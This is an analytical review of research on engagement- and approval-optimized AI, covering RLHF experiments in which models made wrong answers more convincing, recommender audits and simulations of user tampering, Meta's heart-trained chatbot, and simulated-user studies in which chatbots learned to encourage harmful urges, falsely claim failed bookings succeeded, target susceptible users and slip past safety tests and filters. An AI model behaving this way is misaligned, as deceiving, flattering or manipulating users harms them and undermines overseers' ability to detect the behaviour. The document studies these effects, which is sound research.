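To test whether any further training could increase convincing errors, Wen and colleagues trained the models again with a score that did not depend on what evaluators find convincing. The reading model was rewarded only for choosing the correct answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. Correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose much less than before.

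This supports the claim that the first models exploited the evaluators' weaknesses, because most of the effect disappeared when the score changed but the starting models and training method stayed the same. This comparison is close to the best check on premise 4, which is to train a second copy of the model without the preference in question.

In the reading task, however, the new score removed both that preference and any reason for the model to improve its arguments, because it depended only on the choice of answer. Evaluators found the arguments unconvincing and often chose "unsure". A score that rewarded sound arguments might also have made the remaining wrong answers more persuasive. The programming task offers a cleaner comparison, because both scores depended on how the program performed and differed only in how thoroughly it was tested. In that task, the evaluators' confidence became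 a better guide to whether the program worked.

### Criticism of the set-up

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). During training, the program cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, although the passages averaged about 5,000. In 86 to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage. Both the model and its scorer therefore usually lacked the information to identify the right answer, so the model could raise its score mainly by making its answers sound correct.

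The critics repeated the training with the general reward model and first reproduced the original pattern, in which the score rose but accuracy did not. They then restored the full passages, switched to a newer model that could read them, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but removed the full passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the text seems to explain most of the improvement.

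Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They argued that popular training software often cuts off long texts, and that withholding the passage from the reward model simulates people who have no time to check a long document. The second point has some merit, since raters do judge answers whose sources they haven't read. But their paper had presented the set-up as standard practice without mentioning the cut-off texts or the withheld passage, and a developer who wanted accurate answers would try to avoid both.

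The reading experiment is therefore best taken as evidence of what happens when the scorer can't check the facts. It doesn't show that RLHF usually has this effect. The programming result is more reliable. The program also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but the critics wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. They consider it clear that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only how far this experiment shows models acting on that incentive under standard training.

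The critics did not repeat the human evaluation, so we don't know whether the more accurate model's remaining errors were also more convincing. A model can become more accurate while its errors become more convincing. Suppose its accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, and the share of wrong answers that people approve rises from 47% to 70%, as it did in the original experiment. Wrong answers that people approve would then fall from about 24% of all answers to 20%. People would be better off on average, but anyone who received a wrong answer would be less likely to notice.

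### Overconfidence in newer models

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that this problem is built into preference data. Raters often pick a confident answer that is slightly wrong over a cautious one that is right, so models learn to assert things by default. This fits what Hosking and colleagues found, but the paper doesn't measure how much of the confidence in newer models comes from raters.

One way to look for the influence of preferences is to change them and keep the rest of the training the same. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared models trained by direct preference optimization on two different datasets. Those trained on Anthropic's dataset of human choices between chatbot answers gave confident wrong answers to 7.72% of factual questions, compared with 7.32% for those trained on the other, so the choice of preferences made only a small difference.

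Overconfidence can also arise when no rater has shown a preference for confident answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested the calibration of a small model. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers to which it assigns an 80% probability of being right are right 80% of the time. Training the model to imitate correct answers left it well calibrated, but reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization on the same data made its calibration worse. The direct preference optimization used the correct answer as the preferred one and a wrong option or an empty text as the rejected one. Raters' trust in a firm tone could not have caused the overconfidence, so the training method must have.

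A chatbot can therefore become overconfident after preference training without having learned that confidence impresses people. Calibration also concerns a model's internal probabilities, and a poorly calibrated model can still word its answers modestly. A more direct test would count citations, technical terms and confident phrases in a model's answers before and after preference training, then check how many the content justified. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy in open models after each stage of training, and those models would be suitable for this test.

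## What recommender systems learned from clicks and viewing time

Long before they had chatbots to sell, companies were optimizing for engagement with recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or articles each user sees. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes how Twitter's system worked in April 2023. It predicted whether a user would respond to a tweet in any of ten ways, such as replying, retweeting or spending two minutes on it. If angry tweets drew more replies, the system would rank them higher without anyone at Twitter having to decide that anger holds attention.

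A recommender can increase engagement by selecting content that triggers a bias people already have, such as the tendency to notice threats before good news. It can also change its users to make them easier to satisfy. For instance, someone who has become an angry partisan may click on political posts more reliably than someone with mixed views. Field studies support the idea that recommenders exploit existing biases, but the evidence that they learn to change users comes mostly from simulations.

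### Angry posts on Twitter

A feed full of angry posts could mean that the algorithm is exploiting users or that they chose to follow angry people. Milli and colleagues designed an audit to separate the two explanations. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users in the United States installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and said what emotions each one expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

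The table shows how the tweets chosen by the ranking differed from the most recent ones. Differences are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is a small difference and 0.5 SD is a medium one.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
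| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranking also favoured partisan tweets and tweets hostile to a political group (both by 0.24 SD), and it made readers feel worse about the other political side (by 0.17 SD). Readers reported feeling slightly happier after the ranked tweets, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry, since a platform wants its users to return.

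Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranking than with a chronological feed. Yet participants wanted the political tweets it selected less than the ones they would have seen without it, which suggests that the ranking was exploiting a reflex rather than giving them what they wanted. The case is weaker for the ranking as a whole, because participants slightly preferred its tweets when all topics were included. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court (2025)*, which reuses the same data, mentions a common criticism of audits that rely on automated accounts, which is that the algorithms may only reflect preferences they have learned from users. Asking real users what they want is a good way to answer that criticism.

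Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that showed each user the ten tweets they most wanted out of the roughly 20 collected. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But the share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same, because people mainly dropped tweets by their opponents and attacks on their own side. People seem to want some hostility even when asked what they want to see. The pool of tweets was also small, and half were picked for engagement, so it may have included few polite tweets from opponents.

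None of this involves the four biases directly. The researchers cite a theory by Brady and colleagues, which predicts that ranking algorithms also favour prestigious sources. That would be close to an authority cue, but the audit didn't test the prediction.

### Negative words in headlines

Posts in a feed cover different subjects, so it is hard to tell whether people respond to a post's anger or to the news that provoked it. Headline experiments avoid much of this problem. Upworthy, a website that reached about 50 million people a month in 2014, tested several headlines for the same story on randomly assigned readers. *When curiosity gaps backfire* gives an early example of the site's methods, in which a video captioned "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" drew 17 million views after the founders renamed it "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got".

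*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of Upworthy's experiments, with nearly 54,000 headlines and 2.8 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one more negative word would raise the average click rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%.

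That effect is small. A reader who clicked on one of two headlines that differed only in this way would choose the more negative one about 50.6% of the time. Under the RLHF formula, a preference of that size at a pressure of 5 would raise a cue's use from 10% of answers to only 11%. Other features of a headline matter more. In one experiment, a headline ending in "It Still Crushed Me" had a click rate of 1.10%, while another for the same story, with "Troubling" as its negative word, had a rate of 0.66%.

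Upworthy's editors could hardly have spotted the effect of negative words in a single test. The average headline received about 52 clicks, so an extra negative word added roughly one click, while chance alone would often move the total by seven. The pattern is visible only in pooled results, and a recommender that learns from millions of clicks pools them by default.

Premise 1 has some support here, since a more negative headline attracted more readers to the same story. Upworthy randomly assigned readers to headlines, but the headlines differed in more than their negative words, so other differences may have attracted some of the readers. The clicks also don't show whether readers were glad they had clicked.

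Robertson and colleagues found that Upworthy's click rates fell as the site aged, and they infer that its headline style worked best while it was new. Other publishers had meanwhile copied Upworthy's habit of withholding the point of a story to make readers curious. According to *When curiosity gaps backfire*, this lasted until Facebook changed its algorithm to show fewer such headlines.

### Simulations in which a recommender changes its users

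A recommender rewarded only for the next click gains nothing by showing people things they dislike, but that can change if its reward includes later clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) use the term "user tampering" in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* to describe a recommender manipulating people's opinions to increase long-term engagement.

Their simulated recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned one point per click. The five simulated users were defined almost entirely by their click probabilities. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on an article from each of the other sources. The researchers added one rule about how users change. Whenever a left-wing user saw a right-wing article, their chance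 of clicking on left-wing articles rose by a random factor, up to a maximum of 75%. Likewise, seeing a left-wing article raised a right-wing user's chance of clicking on right-wing articles.

Suppose that each right-wing article raises the strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a fifth. If the system shows this user only left-wing articles, the expected total is 12 clicks. If it shows four right-wing articles first, it loses about one click, but the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles reaches its maximum, and the expected total rises to about 20.

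The system learned this strategy by trial and error. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's side, the second quarter mostly showing articles from the opposite side, and the second half mostly showing articles the user now agreed with more strongly. It used the same strategy on partisan users who were not in its training. With the centrist user, whom its choices could not polarize, it recommended centrist articles.

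Kasirzadeh and Evans also propose a test. A recommender exploits user tampering if its choices differ from those it would have learned in a world where recommendations didn't affect what people like. This is the same idea as training a second copy of a chatbot without the preference in question.

Tampering, though, earned the system about as much reward as a simple rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. That rule would have shown partisans a few opposing articles by chance, which may have been enough to polarize them. The system still learned the tampering strategy each time the researchers retrained it.

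*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) used a different kind of simulated user, whose tastes drifted according to a model from earlier research. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards a single spot. One trained only for immediate engagement did the same, but less strongly. Under random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted the other way. A recommender can therefore narrow people's tastes even if its training doesn't reward planning ahead.

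The researchers proposed forecasting such shifts before releasing a system. They trained a model on users' past choices to predict how preferences would change under a new recommender, and in the simulation it did almost as well as one that knew the true rules. To judge a shift, they asked how much users would have liked the items they chose if random recommendations had shaped their tastes instead. By this measure, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the short-term one, which did 40% worse than a third recommender they trained with a penalty for such shifts.

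Random recommendations may not be the right standard, since people welcome some changes in their tastes. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a system has to learn which preferences people want to have. One of the two researchers, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them.

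The larger limitation is that the researchers decided in advance how recommendations change people. The simulations show that a learning system can find and use such an effect if it exists, but not that it exists or is strong enough to be worth exploiting. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice, and Kasirzadeh and Evans call their own environment highly abstracted.

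### Effects on real users' opinions

In experiments, changing what Facebook and Instagram showed people did not detectably reduce polarization, as it should have if the recommenders were strongly polarizing their users. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some users a chronological feed. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but their attitudes did not detectably change. Other experiments at Meta, which reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources, also found no effect on polarization. Later studies of YouTube found that viewers often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which weakens the claim that the platform leads people step by step to extreme videos.

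Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suggest one reason to be careful with these results. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 users of X (formerly Twitter) to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement by 0.14 SD and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect.

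The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and users still see those accounts after they switch the algorithm off. An experiment that only removes the algorithm can miss this kind of influence. But the people who had originally chosen the chronological feed may also differ from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure.

Even so, this is weak support for user tampering. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other. The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and far fewer from news organizations, and what they read may simply have persuaded them. Nothing in the experiment suggests that X's algorithm promoted those posts because they would make users easier to satisfy later.

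*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of alternatives so far, found small effects. It used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The extension either left the feed alone or applied one of five new rankings, which promoted content such as constructive posts or reliable news. On average, the new rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimate that this gap has grown by an average of 0.6 points a year over recent decades.

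One of the more successful rankings added news from ideologically diverse sources. This seems to conflict with the user tampering simulation's assumption that content from the other side makes people more partisan, although news reports may have less of that effect than partisan articles.

Stray and colleagues could alter feeds only on desktop computers, and everyone else on the platforms kept writing for the old algorithms, so they expect a platform could achieve more. In their experiment, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Divisive content is therefore not always necessary for engagement, and a system that learns to promote it may have found only one of several ways to hold attention.

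By contrast, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization (2025)* reports a controlled experiment in which rewarding engagement while personalizing the ranking made audiences more polarized and increased their consumption of ideologically extreme content. Both findings may be right if ranking has a clear effect on what people consume but a much smaller one on what they think months later.

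### A program that learned to steer people's choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether a program could discover weaknesses in human choice without being told what they are. They recorded people playing simple games and trained a small neural network to predict each player's next move. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the network towards a chosen goal. Finally, new participants played against the adversary.

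In one game, participants repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a small reward. In each round, the adversary decided which squares would carry a reward if chosen, aiming to make people prefer one square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it couldn't assign more rewards to the target. The 157 participants still chose the target 70% of the time.

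The adversary steered players by timing the rewards. It began by rewarding the target repeatedly. Once a player had settled on the target, the adversary assigned the other square's rewards to rounds in which the player was unlikely to choose it, so most went unnoticed. By then it rewarded the target only occasionally, which was enough to keep people choosing it. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after one unrewarded try at the other square, and the adversary learned to place the other square's reward in the next round.

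These tactics were tailored to people. The researchers had trained another adversary against a standard learning algorithm, and it steered that algorithm to the target 73% of the time. When the same adversary was used against the neural network that imitated people, it succeeded only 58% of the time.

In a second game, participants had to press a key when they saw a common shape and not press it when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and had no access to their responses. It moved more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people made more mistakes, but kept them spread out enough that participants couldn't prepare for them. Participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

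The third game was about trust. A participant received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of it with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. An adversary trained to maximize its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments once people trusted it, and paid nothing in the last round. Another, trained to equalize earnings, repaid generously early on to encourage investment and left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than random repayments did.

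Nobody had given the adversaries a description of habit, fatigue or trust. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the adversaries' strategies exploit generalized versions of the traditional cognitive biases, but leave the exact relationship to future research. The experiments are good evidence that a system can learn to exploit a weakness that nobody has specified, if doing so raises its score.

These experiments are weaker evidence about what commercial systems do. The training explicitly aimed to steer people, though it did not specify how, and the games were simple and paid participants very little. In a news release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency where he worked, Dezfouli called the research theoretical but its possible implications "potentially quite staggering".

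People also differ in how easily they can be steered. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted small models to behaviour in the first two games and found that a person's baseline pattern of choices predicted their susceptibility fairly well (a correlation of −0.60). About 36% of people resisted the steering. A system with enough data on each user could in principle use these differences to decide whom to target, although the adversaries could not choose whom they played.

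### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

A recommender can only show people posts that already exist, but a large platform has almost every kind of post, even rare ones, so premise 3 is rarely an obstacle. A chatbot is limited by what its starting model tends to produce, but it can respond to one person's own words. For example, it can praise a poem the user has just finished. A recommender can't do that, and the closest it comes to flattery is showing users posts from people on their own side.

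The feedback also differs, because most chatbot training relies on ratings, which are closer than clicks to what people say they want. The finding that engagement ranking promoted political tweets people didn't want therefore applies mainly to chatbots that companies train or select based on usage. But ratings don't remove every bias. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, attacks on the other political side remained. Similarly, people who rate chatbots sometimes reward agreement.

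Detecting a preference as slight as the one for an extra negative word, with an 80% chance of success, would take about 60,000 comparisons between answers with and without the cue. A company that hires raters may never collect that many for a given cue, so training on paid ratings should mostly pick up stronger preferences, such as the one for agreement. Reactions from hundreds of millions of users could reveal much weaker ones.

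The user tampering result applies only to chatbots whose reward depends on what users do later. A chatbot trained on scores for single answers has no incentive to change the user, though it might still do so by accident, as the short-term recommender did in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues. Training on long conversations or return visits would restore that incentive.

The closest parallel to RLHF is the work of Dezfouli and colleagues, because their adversary was trained against a model of people, as a chatbot is trained against a reward model. In the game with two squares, it steered the model to the target 76% of the time and real people 70%, so most of what it had learned still worked. A reward model is a cruder substitute for people because it predicts how they rate an answer, not what they do next. But if its predictions are accurate, a chatbot can learn from it what sways people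 without experimenting on anyone.

We can infer little from the small effects of feeds on political opinions about how strongly a chatbot can influence someone who has asked it for advice. But the feed studies do suggest caution about effects measured right after exposure. In the Twitter audit, readers felt 0.17 SD worse about the other side immediately after reading a tweet, whereas experiments lasting weeks or months have found effects on polarization of about 0.03 SD or none. Cheng and colleagues measured how justified people felt soon after a chatbot had taken their side, and that feeling may also fade.

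## Chatbots trained on user reactions and conversation length

Several companies have trained chatbots on the same kinds of signals that recommender systems use, such as reactions, replies and return visits, and tested the results on real users. Other researchers have used simulated users, which let them look for worse behaviour without endangering anyone.

If a chatbot gets more hearts or longer conversations after such training, its answers may be better, it may have learned to exploit a bias, or it may be gaming the signal, which means raising these numbers without giving people answers they like better. Similarly, a restaurant could improve its ratings by cooking better food, by flattering its guests, or by asking for reviews only from guests who already seem happy.

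### Choosing replies that keep people talking

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early large test at Chai, an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional heroes. The researchers trained a small reward model on records of whether users kept writing after a reply and whether they pressed a button to have the reply rewritten. The app used the reward model's scores only to pick the highest-scoring of four drafts written by its chatbot, a model with 6 billion parameters trained further on novels. The chatbot itself did not learn from the scores.

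The paper's summary reports conversations up to 70% longer and user retention more than 30% higher. The largest increase in length stated in the results section is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. The retention figure comes from a 30-day test that compared three reward models with using no reward model. Selecting replies that users were likely to answer made conversations 23.6% longer and raised the share of users still active on day 30 by 12.1%. Selecting replies that users were unlikely to have rewritten made conversations only 3.6% longer but raised retention by 24.7%. A reward model that predicted both events made conversations 16.8% longer and raised retention by 30.3%.

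The version with the longest conversations was the worst of the three at bringing people back. Users ask for a rewrite when they dislike a reply, and this chatbot was weak by current standards, so Chai may have kept users mainly by showing them fewer bad replies. The star ratings also suggest this. Using a reward model to select for replies with at least three stars out of four lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while selecting for four-star replies made no clear difference.

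But fewer bad replies can't fully explain the higher retention. In the 30-day test, requests for rewrites fell by about 8% with all three reward models, while retention gains ranged from 12% to 30%. Something else about the selected replies probably mattered too. They may have been funnier, more flattering or just more coherent, but Irvine and colleagues did not analyse their content. The experiment shows that selecting replies for engagement raises retention, but not whether it does so by exploiting a bias.

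### Training on hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues trained the chatbot itself. They built a reward model to predict how likely a reply was to receive a heart, using a million replies, a tenth of which had received one. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each with a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness score and 0.3 on a safety score. The versions differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each answered at least a million messages from real users.

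| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in the moderate and aggressive versions. Hearts were rare, so a 28% rise was an increase from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. The smaller rise is less certain, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 19%.

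The baseline lacked only the heart reward, so the test is good evidence on premise 4. The most visible difference was a more positive, "bubbly" tone with more exclamation marks, while reply length hardly changed. For example, when a user expressed thanks, a reply wishing them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity" scored higher than one wishing them a wonderful rest of the day.

The chatbot also began to say goodbye for no reason. Users tend to leave a heart when they end a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The aggressive version overused lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

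These goodbyes are a clear case of gaming the signal, since the user wasn't leaving and no familiar bias makes people want a chatbot to cut them off. But even if every extra goodbye had doubled the chance of a heart, the goodbyes would explain only about two of the 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The warmer tone probably explains more of the increase.

Whether the warmth exploited a bias is less clear. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people may reasonably want a warm reply. If the replies that won more hearts were also the less helpful ones, the tone was earning more approval than it deserved, but we can't tell from the averages whether they were the same replies. Han and colleagues also studied positive tone rather than praise or agreement, so their experiment is only indirect evidence about flattery. Premise 5 remains untested, because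 hearts record users' reactions and not whether they went on to judge or choose badly.

Meta chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. Users whose share of hearts on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in their second week. Enthusiastic users may be more likely both to leave hearts and to return, so the correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts brings people back.

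*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), a paper on live comparisons of chatbots, describes another way a chatbot's score can rise without its answers improving. Users adapt their messages to the replies they get, so a chatbot can score higher by leading them to send messages it handles well. For example, a chatbot might collect more hearts by turning a question about tax into a chat about the user's week, because hearts are more common in personal conversations. Changes of subject can't fully explain Meta's gains, since hearts also rose within categories such as relationship support.

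### How other developers use these signals

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes another commercial chatbot whose developers decided against training directly on users' reactions. They built models that predicted thumbs-up ratings and whether a user would continue the conversation. The predictions largely agreed with the developers' ordinary reward model, but they were too easy to game. Users often skipped the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, so the model favoured long answers over clarifying questions. The frequency of thumbs-up ratings also varied by task, so a model could predict them by recognizing romantic role-play instead of judging the reply.

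Many thumbs-up ratings came at the end of conversations, where the developers say flattery is common. Their examples of flattery are "thank you" and "have a good night", which are closer to Meta's goodbyes than to praise for a bad poem. After a failed experiment, they kept the predictions only as an additional score for ranking candidate answers, which reduces the optimization pressure but doesn't remove it.

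*PushGen* (2025) reports similar caution in a system that writes notifications to promote videos. People clicked more often on notifications that mentioned pop idols or specific numbers. The developers explored reinforcement learning but held back from using it, because it could amplify these preferences until the notifications no longer matched the videos. The fabricated quotation that convinced an evaluator in the experiment by Wen and colleagues also contained specific numbers, so they may be worth watching as a way to make text seem authoritative.

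*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several kinds of user behaviour instead of a single reaction. A developer could then see which behaviour a chatbot was gaming and penalize the gaming. With Meta's chatbot, for instance, a goodbye might have scored well on heart reactions but badly on whether the user wrote again.

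OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings in its GPT-4o update, and its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a less direct use of user signals. A router decides which model should answer a message, and OpenAI continuously trains it on signals that include when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. The router doesn't write answers, but if users preferred the more flattering of two models, it could learn to send their messages to that model.

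Other disclosures are too vague to be much use here. OpenAI has said that the training data for its o3 and o4-mini models included information that users "provide or generate", which could mean their messages, their ratings or both. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a project that grades AI developers on openness, scored the company 0 for explaining how it acquires data.

### Simulated users who rewarded harmful replies

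Companies can't responsibly let a chatbot learn by experimenting on real people how far it can go to get a good rating. Williams and colleagues instead used simulated users in four settings.

| Setting | What the user wanted | What the chatbot learned to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy-like talk | Approval for a harmful urge, such as drinking, gambling or theft | Encourage the urge, sometimes with practical tips |
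| Booking | A flight, hotel, restaurant or event, although the booking tool had failed out of the user's sight | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users did it |
| Politics | An opinion on a disputed issue | Agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view |

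The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. In each round, it talked to many simulated users. A second language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as if they had received a thumbs up, and the lowest-rated sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs down. They trained the chatbot to make replies like those in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely, then began the next round with the updated chatbot.

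Before this training, the chatbot behaved well in nearly all the therapy and booking conversations, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. Within a few rounds it gave harmful replies, which became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction thought of selling medicine from the pharmacy to pay for more tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan "clever" and offered advice on not getting caught.

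Repeated rounds of training help explain how safety training could lose its effect so quickly. Random variation occasionally produced a slightly more encouraging reply than usual, and each round built on the last, just as the cue in the earlier example grew from 0.1% of answers to 30% in three rounds. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

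The therapy and politics settings are the most relevant to the four biases, because there the chatbot won approval by telling users what they wanted to hear. The booking lies worked instead because users couldn't see that the booking tool had failed, so even a user with perfect judgment would have been deceived.

### Learning whom to target

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then had most users reward good advice instead, and the chatbot began targeting the susceptible therapy users. This targeting showed little sign of weakening as their share of users fell to 2%.

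The chatbot could read a short description of each user, which made the gullible ones easy to spot. To test whether it needed such an obvious clue, the researchers replaced the signs of gullibility with a favourite colour. Users who liked red, but not those who liked blue, rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to treat the two groups differently faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful.

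In another version, the chatbot got no description of the users, and both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so it could tell them apart only by how they replied. After training, it gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. A chatbot can therefore target susceptible users without a stored profile, but less accurately.

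Half of the users in these follow-up experiments were susceptible, and the colours perfectly separated them from the other half. Real traits are weaker clues, and a chatbot may need far more conversations to learn from a weak clue about a rare group. But a popular chatbot also has far more conversations to learn from than these simulations provided.

This kind of targeting is harder when paid raters judge the answers. A chatbot usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. When users rate their own conversations, anything they have revealed about themselves can help predict which replies they will reward. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters who chat with the model themselves reveal similar information.

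Meta's live test doesn't show whether chatbots in real products target susceptible users. The chatbots trained on heart reactions gained most in emotional conversations, but someone who wants to role-play isn't necessarily easy to manipulate. To test for targeting, Meta would have had to compare users within the same kind of conversation and check whether the more susceptible ones received different replies.

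### Why tests and filters missed it

Williams and colleagues tested their trained chatbots for toxic language and for sycophancy, using Sharma and colleagues' quiz and feedback tests for the latter. Many of the harmful chatbots scored about the same as before training. When only 2% of the therapy users in training were susceptible, the scores did not differ from those before training.

The tests missed the behaviour because quiz questions don't recreate the situations that triggered it, such as a conversation with a gullible user who wants permission to drink. To catch targeting, developers would have to inspect conversations like the ones in training, including those with small subsets of users.

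Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up as much as three quarters of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the general tests, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought it had worked.

The researchers also tried having another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but not reliably. In the booking setting, the filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But users still gave low ratings when the chatbot admitted an error, so it learned to discourage people from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

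In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned to encourage harmful urges anyway. It seems to have generalized from borderline replies that the filter let through. A filter can therefore screen individual conversations well without preventing the overall change in the chatbot's behavior.

### How realistic the simulated users were

An obvious objection is that the experimenters designed certain simulated users to reward harmful advice, then found that the chatbot gave those users harmful advice. Some details were also unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always failed and risky choices that reliably put users in a good mood.

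Williams and colleagues accept that their simulations can't show how often such behaviour would occur in practice, but say they wanted to find out whether it could emerge in plausible circumstances. If chatbots can target 2% of users, the result matters even if only a small minority of real people would reward harmful replies. The researchers also argue that repeating the training with real users would be expensive and ethically doubtful, and they point to the experiments by Wen and colleagues, in which real evaluators approved more wrong answers after the model was trained.

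This is a good reply to the claim that the experiment was circular. How the users were written determined which replies would earn a reward, but not whether a safety-trained model would discover those replies, hide them from most users or find a way around a filter. It is less convincing as a prediction about real users, because the susceptible users in the experiment rewarded harmful encouragement consistently, whereas a real person may welcome it one evening and resent it the next morning.

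Some evidence suggests that real people approve of advisers who mislead them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites a study by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o acted as an adviser with a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose an inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. Because the experimenters supplied the objective, the study doesn't show that training on ratings would teach a chatbot to mislead people, though it does suggest that ratings wouldn't stop one from learning to.

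### Competing for customers, voters and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competing for an audience makes language models less honest. They trained two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news. Twenty characters played by GPT-4o mini chose the message they preferred from each pair. The models then learned to imitate the winning messages. In a second method, called text feedback, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

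Another language model checked the messages for false claims and other harms. The table shows results for the text feedback method. "Lead" is the trained model's win rate against its starting model, minus 50 percentage points. The last two columns show the percentage of messages with misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for elections and social media).

| Task | Model | Lead | Before training | After training |
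| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
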